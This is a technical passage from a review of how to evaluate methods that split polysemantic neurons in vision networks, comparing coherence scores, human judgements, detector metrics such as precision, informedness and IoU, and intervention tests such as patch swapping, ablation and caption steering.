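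Across 54 autoencoders, the correlation between the Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores of individual entries ranged from 0.22 to 0.93, so the two scores are related but not interchangeable. Agreement was generally closest for DINOv3, the encoder with the least built-in similarity between images. The Tversky score still depends on the model under study, because it uses the autoencoder's own entries in place of an outside encoder. Filus and Pokuciński tested it only on autoencoders, but one could apply it to a split by using all the parts in a layer as entries.

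### Whether the judge is independent

Bağcı and colleagues took their embeddings from DINOv2 itself. They argue that a split can only separate concepts the network already distinguishes, so the network's own embedding is the fair standard. However, a method can score well because its parts were built in the same space. They tested this with two alternative methods, which clustered DINOv2's activations and used the cluster centres as parts. Both got higher coherence scores than Bağcı and colleagues' method, DUNE. But DUNE did better when vision-language models judged the images, so the alternatives' advantage was specific to the space in which they were built.

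The same problem affects one result from O'Mahony and colleagues, who report that the images in a group project much further along the group's concept vector than along the original neuron's direction. But the concept vector is the group's average scaled to length 1, so no other direction of that length, including the neuron's, could give the group a higher average projection.

CLIP is more independent because it played no part in these splits, but it may group images differently from the network under study. Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 neuron that seems to respond to triangular shapes, both in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP puts the dogs and the windmills in separate groups, so by its standard a method that divided the neuron into a dog part and a windmill part would have succeeded, even though it would have split a single concept. Dreyer and colleagues found similar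 cases with other abstract concepts and ask whether the goal should be to separate what looks different or what the model represents differently. They also acknowledge assuming that CLIP's similarities could stand in for human judgement, and suggest testing this with people.

Vision-language models can at least be told what to look for. Bağcı and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3 two grids, each with the nine strongest images of one unit or part, and asked which was more coherent. Their prompt defined coherence as having a single, nameable concept, which could be a colour or texture as well as an object. They compared 12 methods in pairs, showed every comparison in both orders to reduce position bias, and took the majority verdict. Here are the results for five of the methods on DINOv2, with two other measures. The CLIP column gives the average cosine similarity between a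 part's 30 strongest examples:

| Method | Comparisons won (%) | Coherence score | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched units | 42.8 | 36.2 | 59.9 |
| Semi-NMF | 78.1 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 55.8 | 51.6 | 64.8 |
| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 57.0 | 56.9 | 65.5 |
| DUNE | 66.9 | 64.9 | 68.0 |

Semi-NMF, the matrix factorisation, won the most comparisons and DUNE came second. But Semi-NMF's coherence score is almost the same as that of the archetypal autoencoder, which won far fewer comparisons, and its CLIP similarity is lower than that of the untouched units. The measures use different numbers of images (9, 100 and 30), so a part with nine similar images followed by a mixture would do well only in the first column. The vision-language models received whole images, while the coherence score uses only the patch that excited the part most.

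DUNE beats the untouched units on all three measures, so its improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of one judge. Its rank relative to the other methods is less certain. On a second network, a vision transformer trained with labels, DUNE won 79% of its comparisons and Semi-NMF only 47%. Bağcı and colleagues also compared DUNE with four sparse autoencoders in eight further settings, varying the layer, model and number of parts. DUNE had the highest coherence score in all eight, but the vision-language models ranked it first in only four.

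### People as judges

O'Mahony and colleagues tested concept vectors from the first eight neurons in their layer on eight people, three of them experts. In each of four questions, participants had to find an intruder among images from one concept vector. The intruder came from another vector, usually of the same neuron. All 32 answers were correct. Participants also judged whether a given label suited each of four sets of images, and agreed that it did 97% of the time (31 of 32 answers).

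The participants' answers leave little doubt that those image sets were easy to tell apart, but there were only four intruder questions. Even if only half of all concept vectors could pass such a test, four chosen at random would all pass one time in sixteen. Spotting an intruder is also easier than confirming that the other images share a single concept. A group that mixed apples with tennis balls would pass if the intruder were a football pitch. Agreeing with a label is also easier than thinking of the same label independently.

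Multiple-choice tests can also overstate how well people understand a unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier test that showed people images with very high and very low activations for a neuron, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. They replaced the high-activation images with ones from the middle of the neuron's range, which should have reduced accuracy to chance, or 50%. Participants still got 60.0% right for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the option that resembled the low-activation images. ResNet-50 had scored higher than the transformer in the original test, but the transformer came out ahead when scores were measured from these baselines.

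For their main study, Colin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. Two had learned from class labels, and the other four were foundation models, trained on broad data for use in many tasks. Participants saw the nine images that most strongly activated an entry, heat maps of where it was active, and a synthetic image that activates it. They responded without multiple choice, either by clicking where they expected the entry to be active in a new image or by describing in words what it responded to. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

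The foundation models' entries were harder to interpret than those of the same-sized labelled model. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the labelled model scored 86, CLIP 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. People's descriptions also agreed less for the foundation models. Models that performed better on standard vision tasks did not have more interpretable entries, though six models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Entries were easier to interpret in models where activation was concentrated in a small area of the image.

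DINOv2 came last for clicking and for agreement between descriptions, yet people were most confident when describing its entries. People can therefore feel sure of a label without understanding what a unit responds to, which matters for the galleries of top images with handwritten labels that papers on splitting often include. Colin and colleagues also question the use of DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations, citing Dreyer and colleagues as an example. This criticism is only partly convincing because Colin and colleagues measured whether people understand the entries of an autoencoder trained on DINOv2, whereas Dreyer and colleagues use DINOv2 to judge which images look alike. DINOv2 could be good at that even if the autoencoder's entries are hard to understand.

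The study is limited as evidence about splits because it didn't include parts of split neurons. The parts produced by DUNE and by Dreyer and colleagues' method may be easier or harder to interpret than the entries it did include. Colin and colleagues also relied partly on an automatic judge, using CLIP to score how well each description fitted the images, although six other encoders gave similar results.

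### Below the top images

The top 100 images make up 0.2% of ImageNet's validation set, and a grid of the top nine makes up about 0.02%. Neither set is much evidence of how a part behaves at moderate activations. Suppose a part has an activation of 10 on 100 cauliflower images and 6 on 1,000 clock images. Its top 100 images all show cauliflowers, but 91% of the images with activations above 5 show clocks.

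One defense of the test is that strong activations matter most, because a part with an activation of 10 adds ten times as much to the next layer as one with an activation of 1. This is a good reason to ignore a clock response of 1, but not one of 6. Coherence scores can also cover more than the top images. The MonoSemanticity score uses a broader set of images and weights them by activation, and the Tversky score includes every image on which an entry exceeds its average. Bağcı and colleagues add a simulation score that covers all the test images, and DUNE had the highest simulation score on DINOv2.

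Bağcı and colleagues' experiments with language models suggest that the concern is justified. They applied DUNE to a small Gemma 3 model, had a larger model explain each part from passages that activated it, and tested whether the explanation predicted which new passages would activate it. When they counted a part as active above 1% of its maximum, some sparse autoencoders did better than DUNE. At a 25% threshold, DUNE scored 85.5, higher than every other method. The explanations seem to fit DUNE's strong responses better than its weak ones. They believe that the threshold matters less in vision models, given DUNE's simulation score there.

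## Testing a part as a detector over all images

To test a part as a detector, one picks a concept and checks, on every image in a dataset, whether the part's activation indicates that the concept is present. This covers the 998 ImageNet classes that a two-class test leaves out. It also covers images that activate the part moderately, nearly all of which are missing from a gallery of top images.

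The argument for this standard is that the claim "this part stands for clocks" is about every image, including the thousands on which the part should not fire. Someone who sees the part fire on a new photograph wants to conclude that the photograph shows a clock. How often that conclusion is right depends mostly on images that nobody would have thought to include in a two-class test.

### From two classes to all of them

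ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. Suppose a part fires (its activation exceeds some threshold) on 45 of the 50 digital clocks, 2 of the 50 cauliflowers and 1% (499) of the other 49,900 images. Three measures of how well it detects clocks are its hit rate (the share of clocks on which it fires), its false-alarm rate (the share of other images on which it fires) and its precision (the share of its firings that are on clocks).

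| | Clocks and cauliflowers only | All 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| False-alarm rate | 2 of 50 (4%) | 501 of 49,950 (1%) |
| Precision | 45 of 47 (96%) | 45 of 546 (8%) |

On the two classes the part looks excellent. Over the whole set its false-alarm rate is even lower, yet 92% of its firings are on something other than a clock. The reason is that there are 999 times as many other images as clocks, so a small share of them outnumbers all the clocks. If *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of images that show the concept, then

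precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With *p* = 0.001 and *h* = 0.9, half of the firings would be clocks only if *f* fell to about 0.09%, or 45 false alarms in 49,950 images. (Some of the 499 photographs may well contain a clock that the class label leaves out, which is a question about labels and would raise the true precision.)

Plain accuracy hides the problem. The part is right on 99.0% of the images, but a part that never fired would be right on 99.9%.

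### Butterfly detectors in AlexNet

Well before anyone split units, one group had reported "object detectors" inside image classifiers and others doubted them, but the two sides measured selectivity in different ways. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied the competing measures to the same units. They analysed about 5,200 units from the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, an early and much-studied convolutional network, using its activations on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly.

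One measure was precision among the 60 images that excite a unit most. The earlier work had called a unit an object detector if this exceeded 75%. Another was class-conditional mean activation selectivity, or CCMAS:

CCMAS = (*μ*_A − *μ*_other) / (*μ*_A + *μ*_other)

Here *μ*_A is the unit's mean activation on images of class A and *μ*_other its mean on all other images. Gale and colleagues also used informedness, which comes from signal detection:

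informedness = hit rate + (1 − false-alarm rate) − 1 = hit rate − false-alarm rate

They calculated it for every class at every threshold and kept the highest value.

By the first two measures, AlexNet seemed to contain many detectors. In one layer, 14 units had a precision above 0.9 and 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9. The signal-detection results were quite different. For example, no threshold made unit 1199 in layer fc6 a good detector of monarch butterflies, although its precision was 0.98 and its CCMAS was 0.92. Its top 60 images included 59 of the 1,241 monarchs, a hit rate of 5%, and its activation was zero for 72 monarchs. Lowering the threshold to reach the maximum informedness of 0.82 raised the hit rate to at least 82%, but Gale and colleagues report that more than 99% of the images that made the unit fire at that threshold were not monarchs.

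Their best unit by informedness, also for monarchs, scored 0.91. They report a "false alarm rate" of over 99% for it, which can't be right by their own definition, because an informedness of 0.91 limits the false-alarm rate to 9%. Their next sentence shows that they mean the share of the unit's firings that were on other images. Even that figure is slightly too high. Nine per cent of the 720,295 other images is about 65,000, and the set has 1,241 monarchs, so other images could make up at most about 98% of the firings. The correction barely affects the conclusion, because a unit with 98% of its firings on other images still isn't a monarch detector.

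CCMAS is a poor guide for two reasons. First, a unit that is silent on everything except one image of a class gets a perfect 1.0, while a unit whose activation is high for every class but slightly higher for one gets close to 0, even if the images that activate it most all belong to that class. Second, a high score is weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing. Unit 0 in layer fc7 had a CCMAS of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws. In that layer, the average score was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best. Because a unit can score high for two unrelated classes at once, CCMAS can't show that a split has separated them.

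Units whose synthesised pictures showed a recognisable object were not always selective for that object. For each unit, Gale and colleagues used an image generator to synthesise 100 pictures that strongly excite it, and asked at least five people whether the pictures had an object in common. At least 80% of the people said yes for only 4.3% of the convolutional units and 3.1% of the fc6 units. Everyone saw an object in the pictures for convolutional unit 183 and named it as dogs. The photograph that excited this unit most showed a retriever, but the unit's highest CCMAS was for the class "monitor".

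Two later networks gave similar results. Another method had labelled a unit in VGG-16 as a bus detector, but the unit was active on 99% of bus photographs and 49% of the others. Counting any activation above zero is a harsh test, but even among the 100 images that activated the unit most strongly, only 53 were buses.

These results concern ImageNet classes. Gale and colleagues suggest that the butterfly unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than elsewhere, and it could be an excellent detector of that feature. Their results show that the name "monarch detector" was wrong, and a label on a split part can be wrong in the same way.

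### Checking the scores themselves

Precision, hit rate, informedness and CCMAS can give conflicting results for the same unit, so someone has to decide which to trust. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compare 18 scores by first putting them all in the same form. A unit's activation vector lists its activation on every image. A concept vector has a 1 for each image that shows the concept and a 0 for each that doesn't, though it can also hold probabilities. Nearly every published test of a neuron's description can be written as a formula that compares these two vectors.

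Their example has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on only the first three, so the right description is "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images where the unit fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

| Description | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
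| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Of the three measures, only IoU identifies "pet" as the right concept. Precision alone doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because all the firings are on animals, and hit rate alone doesn't distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat".

The names in this table follow Gale and colleagues, who treat the concept as the truth and the unit's firing as a prediction of it. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the firing as the truth and the description as the prediction, so their "recall" is the precision column and their "precision" is the hit rate. Either convention is legitimate, but anyone who compares numbers from the two papers without accounting for the difference will draw the wrong conclusion.

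Oikarinen and colleagues turn the example into two tests that any score should pass. The missing-labels test starts from a correct concept vector and deletes half of its 1s at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds 1s at random until their number doubles, which imitates a description that is too broad. The score should fall in both cases. They rescale all scores to between 0 and 1 and require a fall of more than 0.001 on over 90% of units, both for real units in vision and language models and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

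A perfect clock part has an activation of 1 on the 50 clock images and 0 on the other 49,950 images. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. AUC is the chance that a random image with the label activates the part more than a random image without it, with ties counting half. Mean activation difference is the average activation on images with the label minus the average on images without it.

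| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hit rate | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| Mean activation difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.5 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

AUC and mean activation difference hardly react to the missing labels. The 25 clocks that lost their label now count as false alarms, but they vanish among nearly 50,000 unlabelled images. For a concept that appears in a tenth of all images the same test causes a clear drop, so the failure comes from rarity. Reversing the roles in the AUC, so that the label has to predict the firing, only moves the weakness to the extra-labels test. (Oikarinen and colleagues call this reversed version "AUC" and the usual one "inverse AUC". Both fail.)

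Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and AUPRC (the area under the curve of precision against hit rate). A score based only on top images measures precision, which didn't fall for any real unit when Oikarinen and colleagues added extra labels. Including some random images doesn't fully fix this. When they computed correlation on 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random, adding labels lowered the score for only 60% of units, compared with more than 99% when they used all the images.

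### Why the missing-labels test matters for splits

Oikarinen and colleagues treat polysemanticity as a case of an overly narrow description. If a unit responds to clocks and cauliflowers, "clock" covers only half of what activates it. The missing-labels test is therefore the more important of the two tests for checking a split, because a score that fails it may be nearly perfect for an unsplit unit.

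A unit that fires on all 50 clocks and all 50 cauliflowers, and on nothing else, has an AUC of 0.9995 as a clock detector. A perfect split that removes every cauliflower can raise the AUC only to 1, but it doubles the IoU from 0.5 to 1. Anyone who reported only the AUC could therefore conclude that this split achieved almost nothing, or take a bad split's high score as proof that it worked.

The same objection applies to informedness, which Gale and colleagues relied on to correct the other measures. The mixed unit has an informedness of 1 − 50/49,950 = 0.999. The part with 45 clocks among 546 firings has an informedness of 0.89, close to the best butterfly unit's. Informedness is a rescaled form of what Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse balanced accuracy, which fails their missing-labels test. Gale and colleagues still reached a sound conclusion because they also reported what share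 of the firings were monarchs.

Scores that pass can still have other faults. Cosine similarity changes if a constant is added to every activation. Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of a set of units with known concepts, then checked how well each score matched units to concepts. Cosine similarity went from among the best scores to almost useless (the paper's text and table disagree on the exact figures), while no other score changed. An explicit split has to divide the original unit's bias among the parts, and each share is a constant added to that part's activations. Two splits with the same weights could therefore get different cosine scores because they divide the bias differently. Correlation avoids this problem because it subtracts the average first. Halving the activations also leaves correlation unchanged, so both parts of a half-and-half split would get the original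 unit's score.

Some direct evidence also favours correlation. The concept for each unit in a classifier's final layer is known in advance, so one can test whether a score ranks the right description above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU and F1 0.81, and precision in the top images 0.67. (IoU and F1 always give the same ranking, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).) Oikarinen and colleagues warn that final-layer units may differ systematically from hidden units, which are the ones people split.

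### Predicting a part's activation from one concept

Correlation can also test a description of a unit without a threshold for firing. The description is used to predict the unit's activation on every image, and the correlation between predicted and actual activations is called a simulation score. In vision, this score comes from Oikarinen and Weng's *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which describes a unit by several weighted concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) gives the example "2.7 · dog + 1.5 · cat" and notes that complex descriptions are usually more accurate but harder to understand.

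That kind of accuracy doesn't show whether a split has separated concepts, because a thoroughly mixed unit could score well if its description could list everything it responds to. Bağcı and colleagues therefore restrict the description to a single concept, which gives the score its name, SIM@1. A unit can then score well only if one concept predicts when it is active and how strongly.

The test first uses a vision-language model, SigLIP2-Base, to estimate how strongly each candidate concept is present in a set of images. It uses these estimates to choose the one concept that best explains the unit. A larger model from the same family then estimates how strongly that concept is present in images that were not used to choose it. Multiplying these new estimates by a fitted weight gives the unit's predicted activations. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations,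 averaged over all units and multiplied by 100. With a single concept, a positive weight only rescales the predictions, so it does not affect the correlation.

Using a second model makes it less likely that a concept is chosen because of one model's quirks. But the two models are related and may make some of the same mistakes.

On DINOv2, the original units scored 10.49, the parts that DUNE produced scored 34.09, and the best sparse autoencoder scored 33.01. DUNE's lead over the autoencoder is small, given that DUNE's score varied by 0.85 (one standard deviation) across three samples of training data, but the improvement on the original units is clear. Bağcı and colleagues had expected DUNE to do worse here because its parts keep their weak activations, while most sparse autoencoders set them to zero. Weak responses to the wrong things lower a score that covers every image. They also report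 that parts made by dividing the weights at random scored substantially lower, so having more units doesn't explain the gain.

In absolute terms, 34.09 is modest. An average correlation of 0.34 means that the concept accounts for about 12% of the variation in a part's activation, compared with about 1% at the original units' average. For a rare concept and a part that is simply on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times hit rate. The clock part, with 8.2% precision and a 90% hit rate, would get √(0.082 × 0.9) = 0.27. An average of 0.34 is therefore compatible with parts that fire mostly on images without the concept.

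Even a perfect part would score below 100, so a low score doesn't only reflect flaws in the part. Suppose a part responds only to clocks, but its activations on clocks are spread evenly between 0 and 20. Even with flawless labels, the correlation would be only about 0.87, because "clock" predicts whether the part is active but not how strongly. Labeling errors by the vision-language models lower the correlation further. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports average correlations of around 0.4 for ordinary units in several networks, using descriptions with more than one concept, which was twice what earlier methods had achieved. The networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that 0.34 from a single concept is respectable for the field, though still far from a complete account of what a part does.

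### Whether the standard asks too much

Oikarinen and colleagues present their two tests as necessary but not sufficient. Failing them is a good reason not to rely on a score by itself, but passing them proves little, as the trouble with cosine similarity shows. Choosing a sound score also doesn't settle how high it has to be. Gale and colleagues call that a question of terminology, but they suggest as a reasonable minimum that a detector should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means that its hit rate and precision should both be above 50%. The clock part with 546 firings meets only the hit rate condition, while the butterfly unit in fc6, with its threshold set at the top 60 images, meets only the precision condition.

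A more serious limitation is that these scores measure how well a description fits a unit, not whether a split worked. A part that responds perfectly consistently to net-like patterns will score badly if no candidate concept describes them well. And because each part is scored separately, a split that produced two identical clock parts and left the cauliflowers mixed up in a third could still have a high average. Comparing the parts with the original unit, using the same images and candidate concepts, partly addresses these problems. In a successful split, different parts of the same unit should also match different concepts, and these concepts should together cover what activated the original unit. The reported SIM@1 can't show this because it is averaged over all units in a layer.

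The amount of human labeling is another obstacle. Judging top images takes only a few dozen pictures, but measuring the hit rate requires finding the clocks on which the part stayed quiet, and there are only 5 of those among 49,454 quiet images. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one about a tenth of the time. Class labels and vision-language models make the search easier, but the hit rate then depends on how accurate their labels are. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest sampling strongly activating images more heavily and correcting for this in the score, but they leave the design of such a study to future work. When they wrote, they knew of no study with human judges that used a score that passes both of their tests. *Beyond Top Activations*, from the same year, reports a large crowdsourced study that includes images beyond the top ones.

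The most important objection is that a part can be useful to the network without being a complete detector, because a later layer never has to rely on one part alone. The clock part fires on 90% of clocks and 1% of other images, so its firing multiplies the odds of a clock by 90, from 1:999 to about 1:11, which is the 8% precision given earlier. If a second part had the same rates and its errors were independent of the first part's, both firing together would raise the odds to about 8:1, a precision of 89%. The pair would catch 81% of the clocks. Such combinations should be common under superposition, where a concept is spread over many units.

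This is a good argument against discarding every part with low precision, but it doesn't justify the label. A part whose firings are 8% clocks provides evidence of clocks, yet anyone who labels it "clock" will misread 501 of its 546 firings. None of these scores can show whether the network combines the part with others in this way, because they measure only the part's activation, not what later layers do with it.

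## Intervening on the image or on the part

Suppose that nearly every digital clock in ImageNet stands on a bedside table, and that such tables rarely appear anywhere else. A part that responds to the tables would pass all the tests described so far. It would fire on images of clocks but not on images of cauliflowers, its top images would all show clocks, and it would have a high hit rate and precision over all 50,000 images. Editing the clock out of a photograph and measuring the part again would reveal the mistake, because the part would still respond to the table. Counting more images wouldn't help, because clocks and tables almost always appear together in the data.

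Likewise, only silencing a part can show whether the classifier's prediction would change without it.

### Swapping patches in the image

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, changed the image. For each channel in two late blocks of a ResNet-50, they collected the 50 image patches that excite it most and sorted them into two to five clusters by their CLIP embeddings. They then picked ten channels from the last block that scored high on their Polysemanticity Index, which rates how clearly a channel's top patches fall into distinct groups. In an image, they replaced the patch where the channel's activation peaks and measured how the activation changed. They compared a patch from the same cluster with four controls:

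| Change to the image | Change in activation |
|---|---|
| Patch from the same cluster, at the peak | +0.15 on average |
| Patch from another of the channel's clusters, at the peak | Decrease |
| Patch from an unrelated channel, at the peak | Decrease |
| Patch from the same cluster, at a random position | About 0 at the original position |
| Modification of a different region | No similar increase |

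The 0.15 is relative to the channel's typical range of activation. The same-cluster patches differed significantly from every control.

The increase is informative, but its size depends on which images received the patches. If the response depended only on the patch, and the old and new patches both came at random from the same cluster, the average change would be zero, because swapping a weak patch for a strong one would be as likely as the reverse. An average increase therefore means that the new patches were stronger than the old ones, or that their new surroundings raised the response.

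The decrease in the second row is harder to explain. If a channel responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, replacing a clock with a cauliflower should leave its activation roughly unchanged, since both patches are among the 50 that activate it most. Gupta and Kumar take the decrease as evidence that the channel responds specifically to one prototype. But a channel with two concepts has two prototypes, and it is polysemantic only if it responds to both.

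One explanation is that the two clusters activate the channel to different degrees. If clock patches produce an activation of 10 and cauliflower patches 8, swapping a clock for a cauliflower lowers the activation by 2, and the opposite swap raises it by 2. The average change would be negative if most of the images came from the stronger cluster. Another explanation is that the surroundings matter. Channels this late in a ResNet-50 respond to a large area of the image, and a cauliflower pasted onto a bedside table lacks the leaves and soil that may have helped to activate the channel in the original photo. In that case, swaps in both directions would lower the activation. The least welcome explanation is that the second cluster's patches owed most of their activation to their original surroundings, so the content that CLIP grouped together isn't what activates the channel.

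Comparing the second and third rows could help distinguish these explanations. If a cauliflower patch left the activation at 8 and a patch from an unrelated channel left it at 1, the channel would clearly respond to cauliflowers. If both left it at 1, the evidence for a second concept would be weak. Gupta and Kumar describe both decreases as significant, but they don't discuss how the decreases compare in size or why a second concept should lower the activation at all.

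They also conclude from the fourth row that the channel is sensitive to the feature's position. That doesn't follow, because a convolutional channel applies the same weights everywhere, so a patch pasted in a new position should excite the channel there. They measured the activation at the original position, where the original patch presumably remained. This control mainly shows that pasting something into the image doesn't by itself raise the activation elsewhere.

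### Applying the swap to the parts

Replacing one of a unit's concepts with the other is a confusing test of the whole unit, but it would be an excellent test of its parts. Recall the invented unit with weights (2, 1, 2, 1), which has an activation of 8 on both clocks and cauliflowers. If someone replaces the clock in a photograph with a cauliflower and nothing else matters, the three ways of dividing the weights give these results:

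| How the weights are divided | Whole unit | Part A | Part B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets the first two, B the last two | 8 → 8 | 8 → 0 | 0 → 8 |
| Each gets half of every weight | 8 → 8 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| A gets the first and third, B the second and fourth | 8 → 8 | 6 → 6 | 2 → 2 |

Swapping one concept for the other in a photograph lowers one part's activation and raises the other's only if the split separates the concepts. A two-class test would give the same numbers here, but the swap also keeps the rest of the photograph constant, so a part that responds to bedside tables would stay active after the clock beside the bed was replaced.

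Pasting creates edges and mismatched lighting, so the test would need a control that replaces the clock with a different clock, which should change neither part much. A second control would replace the clock with blank wall, which should deactivate the clock part without activating the cauliflower part. A patch also has several properties, so another edit could remove only the clock's digits and keep its casing. For a virtual split, one would check whether the image's assignment changes with the patch. Gupta and Kumar swapped patches only for whole channels, so their results don't show how well any split would do.

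### Removing one part at a time

To find out what a part does, one can set it to zero and see how the output changes. The evidence is most convincing when removing part 1 makes the network worse at concept 1 without affecting its performance on concept 2, and removing part 2 does the reverse.

Testing whether the parts separate two concepts requires removing each part in turn. Suppose that removing the clock part lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on clocks and 1 point on cauliflowers. The clock part may be specific to clocks, or the network may just recognise clocks less reliably, so that almost any damage would affect them more. If removing the cauliflower part lowers accuracy by 1 point on clocks and 8 on cauliflowers, that result rules out the second explanation.

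Accuracy has to be measured separately for each class. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, describe work by Zhou and colleagues in which removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the classes those units favoured. Overall accuracy sometimes hid these losses because accuracy on other classes rose.

A part may still represent the concept even if removing that part has no effect. Leavitt and Morcos point out that several units may carry the same property, so the network can lose any one of them without much harm. This is a particular problem for split units, because when a concept is spread across forty units, removing one unit's share will usually leave the concept intact.

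### Why parts that merge again are hard to tell apart

In DUNE and in Hesse and colleagues' network, the parts of a unit merge again before the next layer, so they share the original unit's outgoing weights. This limits what we can learn from removing them.

Take a unit whose activation *a* is the sum of two parts, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and suppose for simplicity that it feeds directly into the class scores. The score of class *k* is then

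score*ₖ* = *vₖ*(*p*₁ + *p*₂) + contributions from other units

where *vₖ* is the unit's outgoing weight to class *k*. Removing part 1 changes the score by −*vₖp*₁, and removing part 2 changes it by −*vₖp*₂. On a single image, both removals move the scores of all classes in the same proportions, which the weights *vₖ* determine. Only the size of the change can differ.

A difference between concepts can therefore appear only when one compares images. Let the outgoing weights be 0.5 to "digital clock" and 0.4 to "cauliflower", and let the split be perfect:

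| Image | Part removed | Change in clock score | Change in cauliflower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Clock part | −4 | −3.2 |
| Clock | Cauliflower part | 0 | 0 |
| Cauliflower | Clock part | 0 | 0 |
| Cauliflower | Cauliflower part | −4 | −3.2 |

Removing the clock part from the clock image lowers the cauliflower score almost as much as the clock score. The classifier may still stop recognising the clock, because classes that the unit has no outgoing weight to keep their scores and may overtake the clock's. The table shows a two-way pattern because each part is active on only one kind of image. With a half-and-half split, every removal would change the scores by −2 and −1.6, so the test can detect an empty split.

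However, all these changes were predictable from the parts' activations and the original unit's outgoing weights. For parts that merge again, the removal test repeats the two-class comparison and adds only a measure of how much the unit matters to each class.

Later layers of any kind receive only the total of a unit's parts, so an experiment that raises one part by a fixed amount can't distinguish it from the unit's other parts. This holds even when the class scores aren't a simple weighted sum.

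Position can partly distinguish a neuron's parts. If a photograph shows a clock on the left and a cauliflower on the right, removing the clock part lowers the channel's activation mostly on the left. Later layers could respond to where the drop occurs, but ResNet-50 averages over positions soon after its last convolutional layer, which discards much of that information.

Sparse autoencoders don't have this restriction because each entry has its own pattern of output across the whole layer. On the same image, removing one entry can therefore change the class scores in different proportions than removing another. Removing parts from many split units at once can also change the scores in different proportions, depending on which units are chosen.

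### Steering a model that writes captions

Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE in this way on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They tried to make the model leave one object out of its description while still mentioning the others. The test used 2,955 image-object pairs, covering 37 kinds of object from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

For an image of a cake, they first asked the model whether there was a cake and measured how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". They gave each part an attribution, which is its activation multiplied by the rate at which that preference changes with the activation. They then selected the smallest set of parts that accounted for a chosen share of the total positive attribution, between 20% and 100%, and set each of them to

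new activation = −*s* × the part's largest activation on the COCO images

Setting *s* to 0 turns the parts off, a positive *s* pushes them below zero, and a negative *s* raises them. The model then generated a description from the altered image representation. A language model judged whether the description still mentioned the cake, and a word search counted how many of the other objects from the original description remained.

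Settings that remove about half of the targets make the methods easiest to compare:

| Units changed | Share of attribution | *s* | Targets removed (%) | Other objects retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 100% | 0.5 | 55.4 | 41.3 |
| Archetypal sparse autoencoder | 40% | 0.5 | 45.0 | 46.0 |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoder | 20% | 1 | 47.7 | 59.9 |
| BatchTopK sparse autoencoder | 20% | 1 | 47.5 | 64.0 |
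| Matching-pursuit sparse autoencoder | 20% | 0.5 | 52.9 | 60.4 |
| DUNE | 80% | 0 | 54.1 | 67.0 |

DUNE retained about 26 percentage points more of the other objects than the original units, and about 7 points more than the matching-pursuit autoencoder. When Bağcı and colleagues switched off all the parts with positive attribution, they removed 69.1% of the targets and retained 56.3% of the other objects, the best result of any method as measured by the product of the two rates.

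The autoencoders were at a disadvantage even before any suppression. Replacing the original activations with the archetypal autoencoder's reconstruction left only 80% of the other objects in the descriptions. DUNE retained 97%, the same as the original units. This advantage comes from DUNE's exact reconstruction, so it isn't evidence that DUNE separates concepts better.

Comparing DUNE with the original units raises a different problem because the parts of a unit share outgoing weights. All the parts therefore affect the model's preference for "Yes" at the same rate, and their attributions differ only because their activations do. Suppose that raising a unit's activation favours "Yes", and that its activation of 1 is the sum of two parts, 6 and −5. Switching off the whole unit lowers its activation by 1, to 0. Switching off only the part with positive attribution lowers it by 6, to −5, which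 pushes the model much harder towards "No".

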